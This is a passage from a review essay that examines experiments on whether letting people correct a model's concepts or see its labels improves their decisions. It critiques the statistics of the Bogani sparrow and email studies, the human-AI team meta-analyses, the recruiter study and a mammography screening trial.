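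Furby and colleagues also cite a document recommender that Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2023. It infers a person's interests from documents she supplies and represents them as concepts. Users edit this profile by selecting or deselecting concepts, which directly changes the recommendations (*A Survey of Controllable Learning*, 2024). Furby and colleagues report that in a study with 20 people, edits improved the recommendations by 20% to 47%. A rival system improved by 18% to 40%, so most of the benefit may come from letting people adjust the system at all.

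Edits are easier to get right here because people know their own interests best. A user who removes "robotics" from her profile can hardly be wrong, whereas a clinician can misjudge whether a lesion is scaly. Edits can also help when the profile belongs to someone else. In *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024), two computer scientists improved search results by editing profiles that came with 45 test queries.

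The more recent *CLEAR* (2026) describes a deployed recommender that uses such profiles and gives a user's edits lasting priority over the interests it infers. The paper measures whether those edits change the recommendations. A better list of recommendations is already most of what the user wanted, which is not true of a label for a skin lesion.

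## Do people who can correct concepts decide better than people who see only a label?

Each group in Furby and colleagues' blackjack study had 13 people, too few to settle whether overriding concepts improves decisions. Bogani and colleagues ran two larger experiments, with 705 people and 6,959 decisions in all. They compared people who could override concepts with people who had no model, people who saw only the model's label, and people who saw concepts but couldn't change them. In both experiments, people who could override concepts scored slightly higher than those who saw only the label, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

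### The two experiments

In the email study, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the sparrow study, 342 people told Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. The researchers chose the two tasks for their contrast. Most people have some practice at judging emails, but the email concepts are vague. "Problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction" point to fraud, while "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request" point to a legitimate email. Few people can tell sparrows apart, but the sparrow concepts, such as a white throat, are easy to see.

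The emails were real, but the researchers removed the senders' addresses. A suspicious address often reveals a fraud, and none of the six concepts covers it, so with the addresses visible, participants could have ignored the model and still done well.

Each person judged ten items, drawn at random from 30 emails or 20 photographs. In both studies, the model's first label was right on eight of the ten. Participants never found out whether their answers were right, but the five most accurate people in each condition earned a £5 bonus. The researchers warned everyone who had a model that it could make mistakes.

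| What people had | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts they could override | 83% | 83% |

On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with no model, and the three kinds did not differ significantly from one another. On sparrows, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people without a model, whether the concepts were fixed (p = .016) or could be overridden (p = .005), but people who saw only a label did not (p = .51).

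A direct comparison found no significant difference between people who could override concepts and people who saw only a label, either on sparrows (p = .64) or on emails (p = 1). The sparrow results therefore don't prove that concepts help where a label alone doesn't, because one group's result can be significant and the other's not even when the two groups differ little.

These p-values are strict because Bogani and colleagues multiplied each by six, the number of comparisons, to guard against chance findings. Without that correction, the p-value for sparrows is about .11. Converted into percentages, the published odds ratios are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 percentage point to a gain of nearly 10 on sparrows, and from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6 on emails. Overrides could still help, but any benefit over a plain label was too small to detect with groups of about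 90 people.

### What a wrong label does to people

People's accuracy with right and wrong labels, measured separately, is more informative than their overall score. For sparrows with overrides, the model's label was right 80% of the time, and people were correct in 89% of those cases and in 60% of the rest. The formula T = p·r + (1 − p)·s then gives 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.83, which matches the overall score.

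Bogani and colleagues give all the figures for right labels in the text of their paper. The wrong-label figures marked "about" in the table come from the formula.

| Sparrow study | Model's label right (r) | Model's label wrong (s) | Overall (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 74% | about 69% | 73% |
| Label only | 85% | about 55% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 90% | about 50% | 82% |
| Label and overrides | 89% | 60% | 83% |

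People without a model never saw a label, so the first row shows their accuracy on the same two sets of photographs. They were more accurate than every supported group on the photographs the model got wrong.

This is misuse. With label-only support, people chose the wrong species on about 45% of the wrongly labelled photographs, compared with about 31% for unaided people. The label therefore seems to account for about 14 of the 45 points, though a case-by-case count would include all 45 as misuse. On correctly labelled photographs, the label raised accuracy by 11 points. Because 80% of the labels were right, the label raised overall accuracy by 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 14 = 6 points.

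The inferred figures could be off by four or five points because they come from rounded percentages. We can check them against the paper's supplement, which gives the odds of a right answer in each condition from a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and between items. The next table converts these odds into percentages for a typical participant and a typical item.

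| Items the model got wrong | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 70% | 73% |
| Label only | 57% | 57% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 72% | 55% |
| Label and overrides | 66% | 63% |

The order for sparrows is the same as before, and unaided people again did best. After correction for twelve comparisons, none of the other three groups differs significantly from unaided people (p = .10 for label only, .06 for fixed concepts and .92 for overrides). Without the correction, the p-values for label only and fixed concepts would be below .01. The evidence for misuse is fairly good for those two groups and weak for people with overrides.

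It also rests on only four sparrow photographs that the model got wrong, and each person saw two of them. One unusually misleading photograph could change s a lot. The email study relied on six wrongly labelled emails in the same way.

Seeing concepts seems to have helped people when an email's label was wrong. Those with fixed concepts got 68% of the wrongly labelled emails right, compared with 55% for the label-only group (p = .047). Fixed concepts gave no such help on sparrows. Perhaps a list of reasons helps people spot a wrong label when they already know the subject, and otherwise makes the label more convincing. But each study had so few items that this difference may not mean anything.

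*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) shows the same pull towards wrong labels more directly, because each clinician answered before and after seeing the model's answer. Clinicians' accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. In 102 assessments, the clinician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the clinician switched to the model's answer in 24 of them. Clinicians were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the model, they adopted its answer 39% of the time if it was right and 30% of the time if it was wrong.

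### Which concepts people changed

People were more likely to override the concepts they were meant to override than the others. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that differed from the reference annotation and 5% of those that matched it. On emails, the rates were 22% and 9%.

At those rates, people still left most of the model's concept errors in place. About a third of the people who could override concepts never did so (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on sparrows). The rest changed only about half of the wrong sparrow concepts and a third of the wrong email concepts. Even these rates may be inflated, because people were instructed to adjust the concepts to match their own view even when they agreed with the label, which a busy radiologist would have little reason to do.

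Such overrides make the concepts more accurate only if enough concepts were wrong to begin with. Corrections outnumber new mistakes if the encoder is wrong on more than about 13% of concepts at the sparrow rates, or about 29% at the email rates. The published precision and recall figures imply that the email encoder differed from the dataset on only about 10% of concept values across 1,000 test emails. For every 100 concept values, people would then correct about 2 and make about 8 correct ones wrong. The emails in the study were harder than average, so the actual ratio of corrections to new mistakes was probably better.

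Some of the supposed mistakes on emails may also have been reasonable differences of opinion. Language models labelled the dataset's concepts, guided by expert annotations of a subset. When two of the researchers independently annotated the emails used in the study, they agreed on 74% of the concepts, compared with 90% for the sparrow photographs.

The sparrow encoder had a different weakness, in that roughly 38% of its concept values on the 59 test photographs differed from the dataset's. It marked about 54 of the birds as having a striped chest, although only 30 belonged to the striped species. Its labels were still right 81% of the time because f uses the graded concept values. The photographs people saw had fewer concept errors, with at most two of the six concepts wrong on any photograph that had a right label.

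Overriding was associated with better decisions about sparrows but not about emails. People were right on 88% of the photographs where they overrode something and 79% of the rest (p < .001). The pattern held among people who used overrides at least once, so it doesn't just reflect a difference between engaged and unengaged participants. For emails, the figures were 82% with an override and 83% without.

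The sparrow result is the best sign in either study that overriding concepts might itself help people decide. But people chose when to override, so the result could have other explanations. Someone who can see the chest clearly is more likely both to correct "striped chest" and to name the right species. Someone who has already identified the species may also correct the concepts afterwards, as the instructions asked.

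### Dropping the people who never clicked

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs can improve on a plain label, particularly through their interactive part, if people actively use it. This conclusion depends on a second analysis of the sparrow data, which excludes the 30 people who could use overrides but never did. The remaining 56 scored 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = .049).

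The 30 people left out must have scored about 77%, a little below the label-only group. They may have been less interested in the task. The label-only group presumably included such people too, but they stayed in the analysis because they had no buttons to ignore.

Removing inattentive people from only the override group can make overrides seem to help even if they have no effect. Suppose that in every group, a third of people pay little attention and score 71%, while the others score 83%. Each group then averages 79%. Removing the inattentive third from the override group alone raises its average to 83%, four points above the other groups.

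Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain the general problem in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. Random assignment makes groups comparable, but selecting people by what they did afterwards can make the groups differ again. The resulting bias can go in either direction and be of any size, and it usually can't be measured. They found some form of this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals.

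Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may explain part of the improvement. They argue it is unlikely to explain all of it, because excluding the same kind of people in the email study didn't improve accuracy as much.

Results in their own supplement weaken this reply. Leaving out the non-users raised the override group's odds of a right answer, relative to people without a model, from 1.98 to 2.69 on sparrows (a 36% increase) and from 1.65 to 2.04 on emails (24%). The increase on emails was not much smaller, although the override group's lead over label-only support in that study remained non-significant (p = .26). People were no more accurate on the emails where they used overrides, so the increase in the email study probably came from who remained in the group.

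On sparrows, leaving out the non-users raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on wrongly labelled photographs and from 89% to 91% on the others. Right labels were four times as common, so they contributed about 1.6 points to the overall improvement and wrong labels about 1.0. The remaining users' advantage over the label-only group was significant only when the model was right (p = .031). Most of their lead therefore came from less disuse rather than less misuse, although the paper attributes this improvement, too, mainly to greater resistance to the model's errors.

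The fairest test of overriding compares people who could change the concepts with people who saw the same concepts but couldn't change them. On sparrows, the two groups differed by one point (83% against 82%). The difference was not significant even after excluding people who never used the override (p = .71).

We can keep everyone in the analysis and still estimate the effect on people who use overrides. If having the buttons makes no difference to those who ignore them, the whole one-point difference comes from the 65% who used them, and the average effect on a user is 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5 points. On emails, where both groups scored 83%, the same method gives about zero. Sampling error makes both estimates very uncertain. Comparing with label-only support instead would give about 6 points for sparrows, but that figure would include any gain from seeing the concepts.

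### Who failed the attention checks

Bogani and colleagues recruited 551 people for the sparrow study and kept 342 for the analysis. Nearly all the others failed at least one attention check, an instruction hidden in the on-screen text to catch people who aren't reading. The failures were very uneven.

| Condition | Failed an attention check | Kept for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 130 | 85 |
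| Label only | 38 | 85 |
| Label and fixed concepts | 19 | 86 |
| Label and overrides | 9 | 86 |

About 60% of the people without a model failed the checks, compared with 9% of those with overrides. The researchers suggest that the people without a model overlooked the checks because they weren't used to finding text below the photographs. Continuing to assign people at random would have left the groups very unequal in size, so after the first 400 people the researchers assigned the remaining 151 to whichever conditions still needed participants. Analyzing only the first 400 didn't change the results, but it doesn't correct for the uneven failure rates.

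If the checks removed careless people, those left in the unaided group were unusually careful, and the group's 73% is too high. The study would then understate how much the model helped and overstate how much harm wrong labels did. The label-only group also lost more people than the override group, so the advantage of overrides over a plain label could be larger than four points. If people overlooked the checks, as the researchers think, the exclusions may have had little effect on accuracy.

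The email study's evidence about misuse is more reassuring because the study excluded only 38 of 401 people. The label-only group again did worse than unaided people on the items the model got wrong, but the difference was not significant (p = .22).

### When a wrong concept discredits a right label

Showing people a model's concepts gives them a new reason to distrust it. If the concepts shown include a crest and the bird plainly has none, a user may reject the model's label even when the label is right. Bogani and colleagues looked for this effect in an exploratory analysis of the sparrow photographs that the model had labelled correctly.

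Among people with fixed concepts, each additional concept error multiplied the odds of accepting the right label by 0.72. For example, someone who accepts 90% of right labels when all six concepts are correct has odds of 9 to 1. One wrong concept lowers those odds to about 6.5 to 1, or 87%, and two lower them to about 4.7 to 1, or 82%.

Among people with overrides, the corresponding factor was slightly above 1, so concept errors did no visible harm. (The paper gives 1.12 in the text and 1.21 in the table, and the table's value fits the other published figures better.) This is likely because people who override a concept can see whether it affects the label, which the display alone doesn't show. Someone who removes the crest and sees that the label stays the same learns that the mistake didn't matter.

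This would be an advantage of overrides that the usual simulated tests can't detect, because it doesn't involve changing the label. But the evidence is thin. The difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = .042), and neither group's trend was distinguishable from no effect. Photographs with more concept errors may also have been harder in other ways.

### Confidence, trust and control

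Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 6. On sparrows, the median was 4 for people with overrides and 3 for people without a model (p = .025). People with overrides weren't significantly more confident than the label-only group. On emails, confidence hardly differed between conditions, perhaps because people felt sure of themselves anyway. They gave the highest possible rating to 25% of their email answers, compared with 12% of their sparrow answers.

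Trust in the model, measured with eight questions at the end, didn't differ significantly between the three supported groups in either study. After the researchers excluded people who never used their overrides, answers to one question differed. People who used overrides agreed less than the label-only group that the system "can perform the task better than a novice human user". On a scale from 1 to 7, the median was 3.5 for override users and 4 for the label-only group on emails, and 4 and 5 respectively on sparrows.

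The statement was true on average, since the model was right on 80% of items and unaided people on 73% to 76%. Seeing the model's concept errors may have made people too sceptical of its labels, although people who chose to override concepts may have been more sceptical from the start. The questions didn't separate trust in the concepts from trust in the label, so they can't show whether overriding improved functional specificity.

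People may also want to correct a model for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) let people rewrite the rules a model uses for every case, such as the size above which a house counts as expensive. In a study with 43 people, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them, and the model matched their knowledge more closely.

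Neither outcome measures team accuracy, and both can diverge from it. In a preliminary study with 14 students, most preferred rules that reflected their own reasoning to more accurate ones that the researchers offered. One explained that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". A person who edits a model until it agrees with her makes it easier to follow, but it may also lose its value as a second opinion.

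### One level of model accuracy

Bogani and colleagues kept the model's accuracy at 80% in every supported condition. This makes the conditions easy to compare, but the experiments didn't measure pass-through because the model's accuracy never varied.

If people kept treating right and wrong labels as they did in the sparrow study, pass-through would be r − s, which is about 0.30 with label-only support, 0.40 with fixed concepts and 0.29 with overrides. Raising the model's accuracy from 80% to 90% would then add about 3 points to the team's accuracy with overrides and 4 with fixed concepts. An experiment with one level of accuracy can't show whether people would treat a better model's labels the same way.

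For people who could override concepts, r and s here refer to the model's first label. A person who corrected the chest, saw the label change to Savannah and followed it counts towards s, even though she agreed with the model in the end. So the 40% of wrong answers on wrongly labelled photographs doesn't measure misuse alone. Separating the correction from the final decision would also require the model's accuracy after participants' own overrides, which the paper doesn't give.

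The paper recommends using CBMs when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people are willing to interact. These conditions also go beyond what was tested. The first two come from comparing emails with sparrows, which differ in difficulty, in how clear the concepts are, in whether they are text or pictures, and in how many participants failed the checks. They are sensible design advice, but the two studies can't show which of these differences mattered.

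### Choosing where a model looks

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller experiment in which people could correct a model's attention instead of its concepts. The model was a bird classifier that divides a photograph into a grid of 49 squares and compares them with the matching squares of similar training photographs. Users could change which squares the model used, such as by adding the beak, and see whether its label changed. They then accepted or rejected the model's original label.

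In one study, eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions. Those who could redirect the model were right 73.57% of the time, and those who saw a fixed explanation were right 72.68% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .749). Furby and colleagues cite this study with the two percentages swapped.

The model was right on half of the photographs, so guessing would have scored 50%. People who saw a fixed explanation were right on 85% of the photographs the model got right and 60% of those it got wrong. People who could control the squares were right on 87% and 59%. Sparrow participants with overrides had similar results, 89% and 60%, but the tasks differ too much for the similarity to prove anything.

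Nguyen and colleagues also broke down the results by what happened to the label after people redirected the model.

| Original label | Label after redirecting | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.8% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong one | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong one | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right one | 65.4% |

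People seem to have treated a change of label as a warning. They rejected the original label more often after a change, even when it was right, so the warning only helped when the original label was wrong. A label that stayed the same reassured them whether or not it was right, so testing a wrong label could leave them more convinced of it. However, the rows contain different photographs, so some of the differences may come from how hard the birds were to identify.

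Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of an overall benefit. The birds were mostly large and central, so the model was usually already using the right part of the photo. The model also used only the 50 most similar training photographs, so if none showed the right species, no choice of squares could produce the right label.

Neither explanation covers the last row, where users had steered the model from the wrong species to the right one, raising its accuracy on those photographs from zero to 100%. Users still accepted the original, wrong label in about 35% of these cases, which is only about three points better than when the new label was also wrong. People therefore appear to have responded to the change itself and much less to whether the new label was correct.

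## On other tasks, how much of a model's accuracy reaches its users?

Only a few experiments have let people override a model's concepts, and the one that compared a better model with a worse one was small. In many more experiments, people see a model's answer, sometimes with an explanation, before they decide. These show how much of a model's accuracy people usually manage to use, though they can't show what overrides add.

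### A hundred experiments

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the model alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

The results are in Hedges' g, which, like the d in the second section, expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 would mean a difference of 5 points.

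| Who is better alone? | Comparisons | Team against the better of the two | Team against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| The model | 249 | −0.53 | +0.73 |
| The person | 121 | +0.39 | +0.39 |

On average, people did better with a model than without one, but the team did worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In decision tasks scored by accuracy, however, the team beat both the person and the model in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%). The average gain over unaided people may be somewhat too high, because statistical tests suggested that journals were more likely to publish experiments that found a gain.

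The results depended heavily on whether the person or the model was better alone. When the model was better, the team scored 0.73 standard deviations above the person and 0.53 below the model, so it closed a little under 60% of the gap between them. That percentage is rough because the two figures use different standard deviations, and it is not a pass-through.

More of the model's accuracy reached its users in the fake hotel review task from the first section, where the team closed 14 points of the 18-point gap between people and the model.

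Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the pattern to better judgement about when to trust the model, but a simpler explanation may be enough. Someone who mostly sticks to her own answers will be about as accurate as she is alone. If she is better than the model, changing a few answers for the better will make her more accurate than either she or the model would be alone. If the model is much better than she is, the same habit leaves her well below it.

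Once a model becomes more accurate than its users, the team may therefore stop outperforming the model, but this doesn't mean the team has become less accurate. In the table, people gained more from models that were better than them (0.73) than from models that were worse (0.39).

### What the average leaves out

One reviewer of an early draft of the meta-analysis objected that average performance is the wrong measure for high-stakes work, where people supervise models mainly to catch rare but serious errors. Nature Human Behaviour published the reviewers' comments in its *Peer Review Information*.

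Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and 2 of them are disasters that do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error. If an ordinary error counts as 1 unit of harm, the model's errors add up to 8 + 200 = 208. A team that makes 20 ordinary errors in the same cases does only 20 units of harm, although it is wrong twice as often. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that account for the harm different errors do, but their own results don't account for it.

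Another reviewer was unimpressed by the gain over unaided people, writing that a strong model that improves a weaker person's performance does what Google and Word also do. The reviewer added that calling this "weak synergy" wrongly implies that both sides benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues renamed the gain "human augmentation".

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of the research on chatbots, and many of their models were basic even for that time. In 107 comparisons the model was "shallow", meaning it didn't use deep learning. In another 65 the researchers simulated the advice instead of using a working model.

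Teams with shallow models fell well short of the better partner (−0.59), while teams with deep learning models roughly matched it (−0.02). The average also rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as possible progress, perhaps because researchers have become better at designing such teams. But the tasks and participants also differed from year to year. The reviewer who raised the problem of rare errors expected the opposite trend, with teams seldom beating the model on average as models improve.

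### Did participants have a chance to learn?

To use a model well, people need to know where it fails, which is hard to learn if they never find out whether its answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this lack of feedback is partly why teams did so poorly. They went back to the 74 papers and recorded what participants had been able to learn from. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback.

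The table gives their estimates of how teams compared with the better of the person and the model.

| Condition | Comparisons | Hedges' g (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Berger and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.36 for feedback in general, which means that the data are 2.36 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it doesn't. Someone who started at even odds should now put the probability that it makes a difference at about 70%. For feedback in experiments with explanations, the factor is 21, which would move the same person to about 95%.

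The second figure depends on very few experiments. Going by the descriptions in the supplement, only four papers gave people both feedback and explanations. In one of them, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues deliberately used models about as accurate as their participants, which alone makes it easier for a team to beat both the person and the model. Another is by Alufaisan and colleagues. In a separate meta-analysis of experiments on explanations, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that explanations did more harm in Alufaisan's study than in any other they compared, so feedback doesn't always make explanations useful.

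The supplement lists how many comparisons each of the ten papers contributed. These numbers seem to add up to about 70, not 98, and the difference is unexplained.

None of the 74 papers compared people who got feedback with people who didn't, so the papers with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, one at a time, and the estimated effect of feedback kept the same direction in all 12 analyses. They also found three datasets with results for every trial, in which participants learned to follow a better model over time only when they had informative signals. Feedback is promising, but the evidence for it is modest, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it directly.

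Participants in the sparrow study saw concepts but got no feedback, the combination with the worst results in the table. They still did slightly better than the model. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing, and Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse model

The meta-analyses compare different experiments, so they can't isolate the effect of making a model more accurate. Dell'Acqua tested that effect directly with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested their maths, so there was a right answer for each applicant.

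Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no model or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The instructions stated the model's accuracy. Recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications, and only the last 32 counted.

| Model's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters were right | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 72.3% | 20 |
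| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The accuracies and times for recruiters with a model are the averages for unaided recruiters plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects. Collins (2024), an economics blogger, interprets the accuracy results the same way in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment.

The better model was ten points more accurate, but its users were one point less accurate, for a pass-through of −0.1. Given sampling error, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.2. The experiment is good evidence that most of the extra accuracy never reached the recruiters' decisions, but it doesn't establish that a better model harms the team.

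Dell'Acqua's main claim, that recruiters did worse with the better model, depends on a scale from 1 to 10 that combines whether each decision was right with the recruiter's confidence rating. Recruiters with the 75% model scored about 7.4 on this scale and those with the 85% model about 7.2, a difference on the border of statistical significance (p = .06, or .05 with more control variables). When decisions are scored only as right or wrong, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .52).

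Recruiters with the 85% model spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no model, even though the paper calls the effect "falling asleep at the wheel". Those with the 75% model spent 50% longer. Perhaps they checked its advice against their own opinion because its record was weaker. But they didn't open significantly more of the applicants' details, so it is unclear what they did with the extra time.

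The published figures also imply a large drop in recruiters' watchfulness that is hard to believe. If 53% of decisions agreed with the 75% model and 75.4% were right, recruiters must have rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations. The same calculation gives about 52% for the 85% model. But unaided recruiters were right only 72% of the time, and the instructions described the models' mistakes as close calls, so one of the figures probably doesn't mean quite what it seems to.

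The almost perfect model helped its users much more. Increasing the model's accuracy from 85% to nearly 100% raised the recruiters' accuracy by about 10 points, a pass-through of roughly 0.7. They still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, although they knew it was right more than 99% of the time.

Recruiters had little chance to learn where the imperfect models failed. They saw the model's advice on only eight of the twelve applications with feedback, and a model that is right 85% of the time makes about one error in eight. Recruiting experience didn't clearly help either. Experienced recruiters did slightly better than inexperienced ones with the 75% model, but worse with the other two, apparently because they were more willing to disregard the model's advice.

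Collins doubts that the difference between the two imperfect models would replicate. The instructions described the better model as making "a few mistakes" and the worse one as making "some mistakes", with warmer praise for the better one. This wording could have affected the recruiters, and Collins suspects that the accuracy figures had no effect. If so, a company could avoid the problem by describing its model more cautiously.

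Collins also points out that recruiters using a model with 85% accuracy were only about 74% accurate, and suggests removing people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That is reasonable if average accuracy is all that matters, but the journal's reviewer questioned that assumption.

### Good advice that people don't take

Researchers used to worry mostly about misuse. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a research review in the psychology magazine In-Mind, argues that disuse has become the larger problem because many models are now more accurate than their users. It uses the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it. One reason it gives is that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and approving the model's answer every time feels wrong to them. The students who chose to be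 paid for their own answers instead of the contrast detector's may have felt much the same.

Concern about what other people think also affects how much users gain from a model. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers answered questions alone and then saw advice from a model that was right 85% of the time. None had been more accurate than the model, and all improved with its help. Some finished above 85%, but about a quarter fewer did so when others could see their reliance on the model, even though its accuracy was the same.

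How much a model can help people also depends on how often it is right when they are wrong. Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 cases right and can choose between two models that each get 85 right. The first is right on the same 80 cases and 5 others, so she can get at most 85 with its help. The second is right on all 20 cases she gets wrong and on 65 of the 80 she gets right, so she could get all 100 if she always knew whose answer to use.

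*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reanalyses a dataset in which people stated their confidence in an answer before and after seeing a model's. For each of four tasks, it calculates how much the model's confidence could add to what the person's own answer already conveyed. This amount predicted how much people improved. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the earlier point that fixing errors people already catch doesn't help the team.

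A developer could even choose a less accurate model if it adds more to the team's accuracy. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes a system that switches between specialist models, each less accurate than a standard model. The teams were clearly more accurate with the specialists. However, no one made decisions with the system in this test, and a program predicted whether a person would defer to the model on each image. The result therefore depends on how well the program imitates real people.

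If people give good advice too little weight, they might do better by trusting it more. Kong and colleagues simulated how much the ChatBench workers would gain if they gave each chatbot's evidence the best weight. The gain was about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama. Better trust apparently helps more when the model is better, but even the gain with GPT-4o was smaller than the 3.3 points by which its teams trailed the model alone.

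### Explanations and forcing people to think

An explanation is supposed to help people tell good advice from bad, and a list of concepts is one kind of explanation. Schemmer and colleagues found 11 comparisons between people who saw a model's answer with an explanation and people who saw the answer alone. Explanations made no significant difference (0.07 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). People who saw an answer with an explanation outperformed people with no model by 0.59 standard deviations, so most of the benefit probably came from the answer itself. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect from explanations or from showing the model's confidence.

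In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school entrance test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right, so r rose and s fell, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. An average near zero therefore may not mean that people ignore explanations. The teams were more accurate than either the people or the models alone, but explanations did not add to this gain.

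Showing people how a model works can also distract them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. Those who saw the calculation understood the model better, at least when it used few features, but they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. A long list of concepts might have a similar effect, which would fit the finding that blackjack players did slightly better with three concepts than with the full list.

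*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think before they accept a model's answer. Depending on the design, participants had to make their own decision before seeing the model's, wait for its answer, or ask for it. This reduced misuse compared with showing the model's answer with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced misuse most, and the benefits went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking. A hospital would have trouble keeping such a system in use if its radiologists disliked it.

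Less misuse doesn't guarantee a more accurate team either, because people who become more sceptical may also reject more correct labels (disuse). When a model is right 80% of the time, a one-point rise in disuse cancels out a four-point fall in misuse. At 90% accuracy it cancels out a nine-point fall, and at 95% a nineteen-point fall. Forcing people to think is therefore harder to justify as models improve, unless it helps them pick out the wrong labels or the remaining errors are especially serious.

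### Dividing the work

In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output. Only three experiments divided the work between person and model in advance. Their average result, based on four comparisons, was positive (0.22) but far from statistically significant.

One of the three closely resembles overriding concepts. Min Hun Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists review a model's analysis of a patient and give it feedback on individual features, and the model then produced a new assessment. The therapists alone were right 75% of the time, the model alone 87% and the combination 93%. This is encouraging for human corrections, but as Vaccaro and colleagues describe the study, the 93% is the accuracy of the model's new assessment, which earlier sections called the model's accuracy after overrides. A therapist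 who then made her own decision might have been right more or less often.

In Hemmer and colleagues (2023), a model classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, with no final human decision, and sent the rest to a person. Together they reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. In the third experiment, by Lai and colleagues (2022), people edited a model's draft summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the drafts and 5.8 for summaries people wrote from scratch.

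The best field evidence that a model can help experts also comes from a system that divides the work. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest.

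Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and caused no more false alarms. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI support. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is much stronger evidence of practical benefit than a laboratory experiment with students or online workers can provide. But the AI changed both what radiologists saw and how many of them read each mammogram, so the trial can't separate the effect of its advice from the effect of sorting the mammograms. MIT Sloan's account of the meta-analysis, *When humans and AI work best together*, recommends randomised experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. The Swedish trial had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone,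 so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's accuracy or reduced it. It also didn't compare a better AI with a worse one, so if the next version of the software detects more cancers, we can't tell from the trial how many of them radiologists will act on.

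## Which laboratory findings about automation fail for language and vision models?

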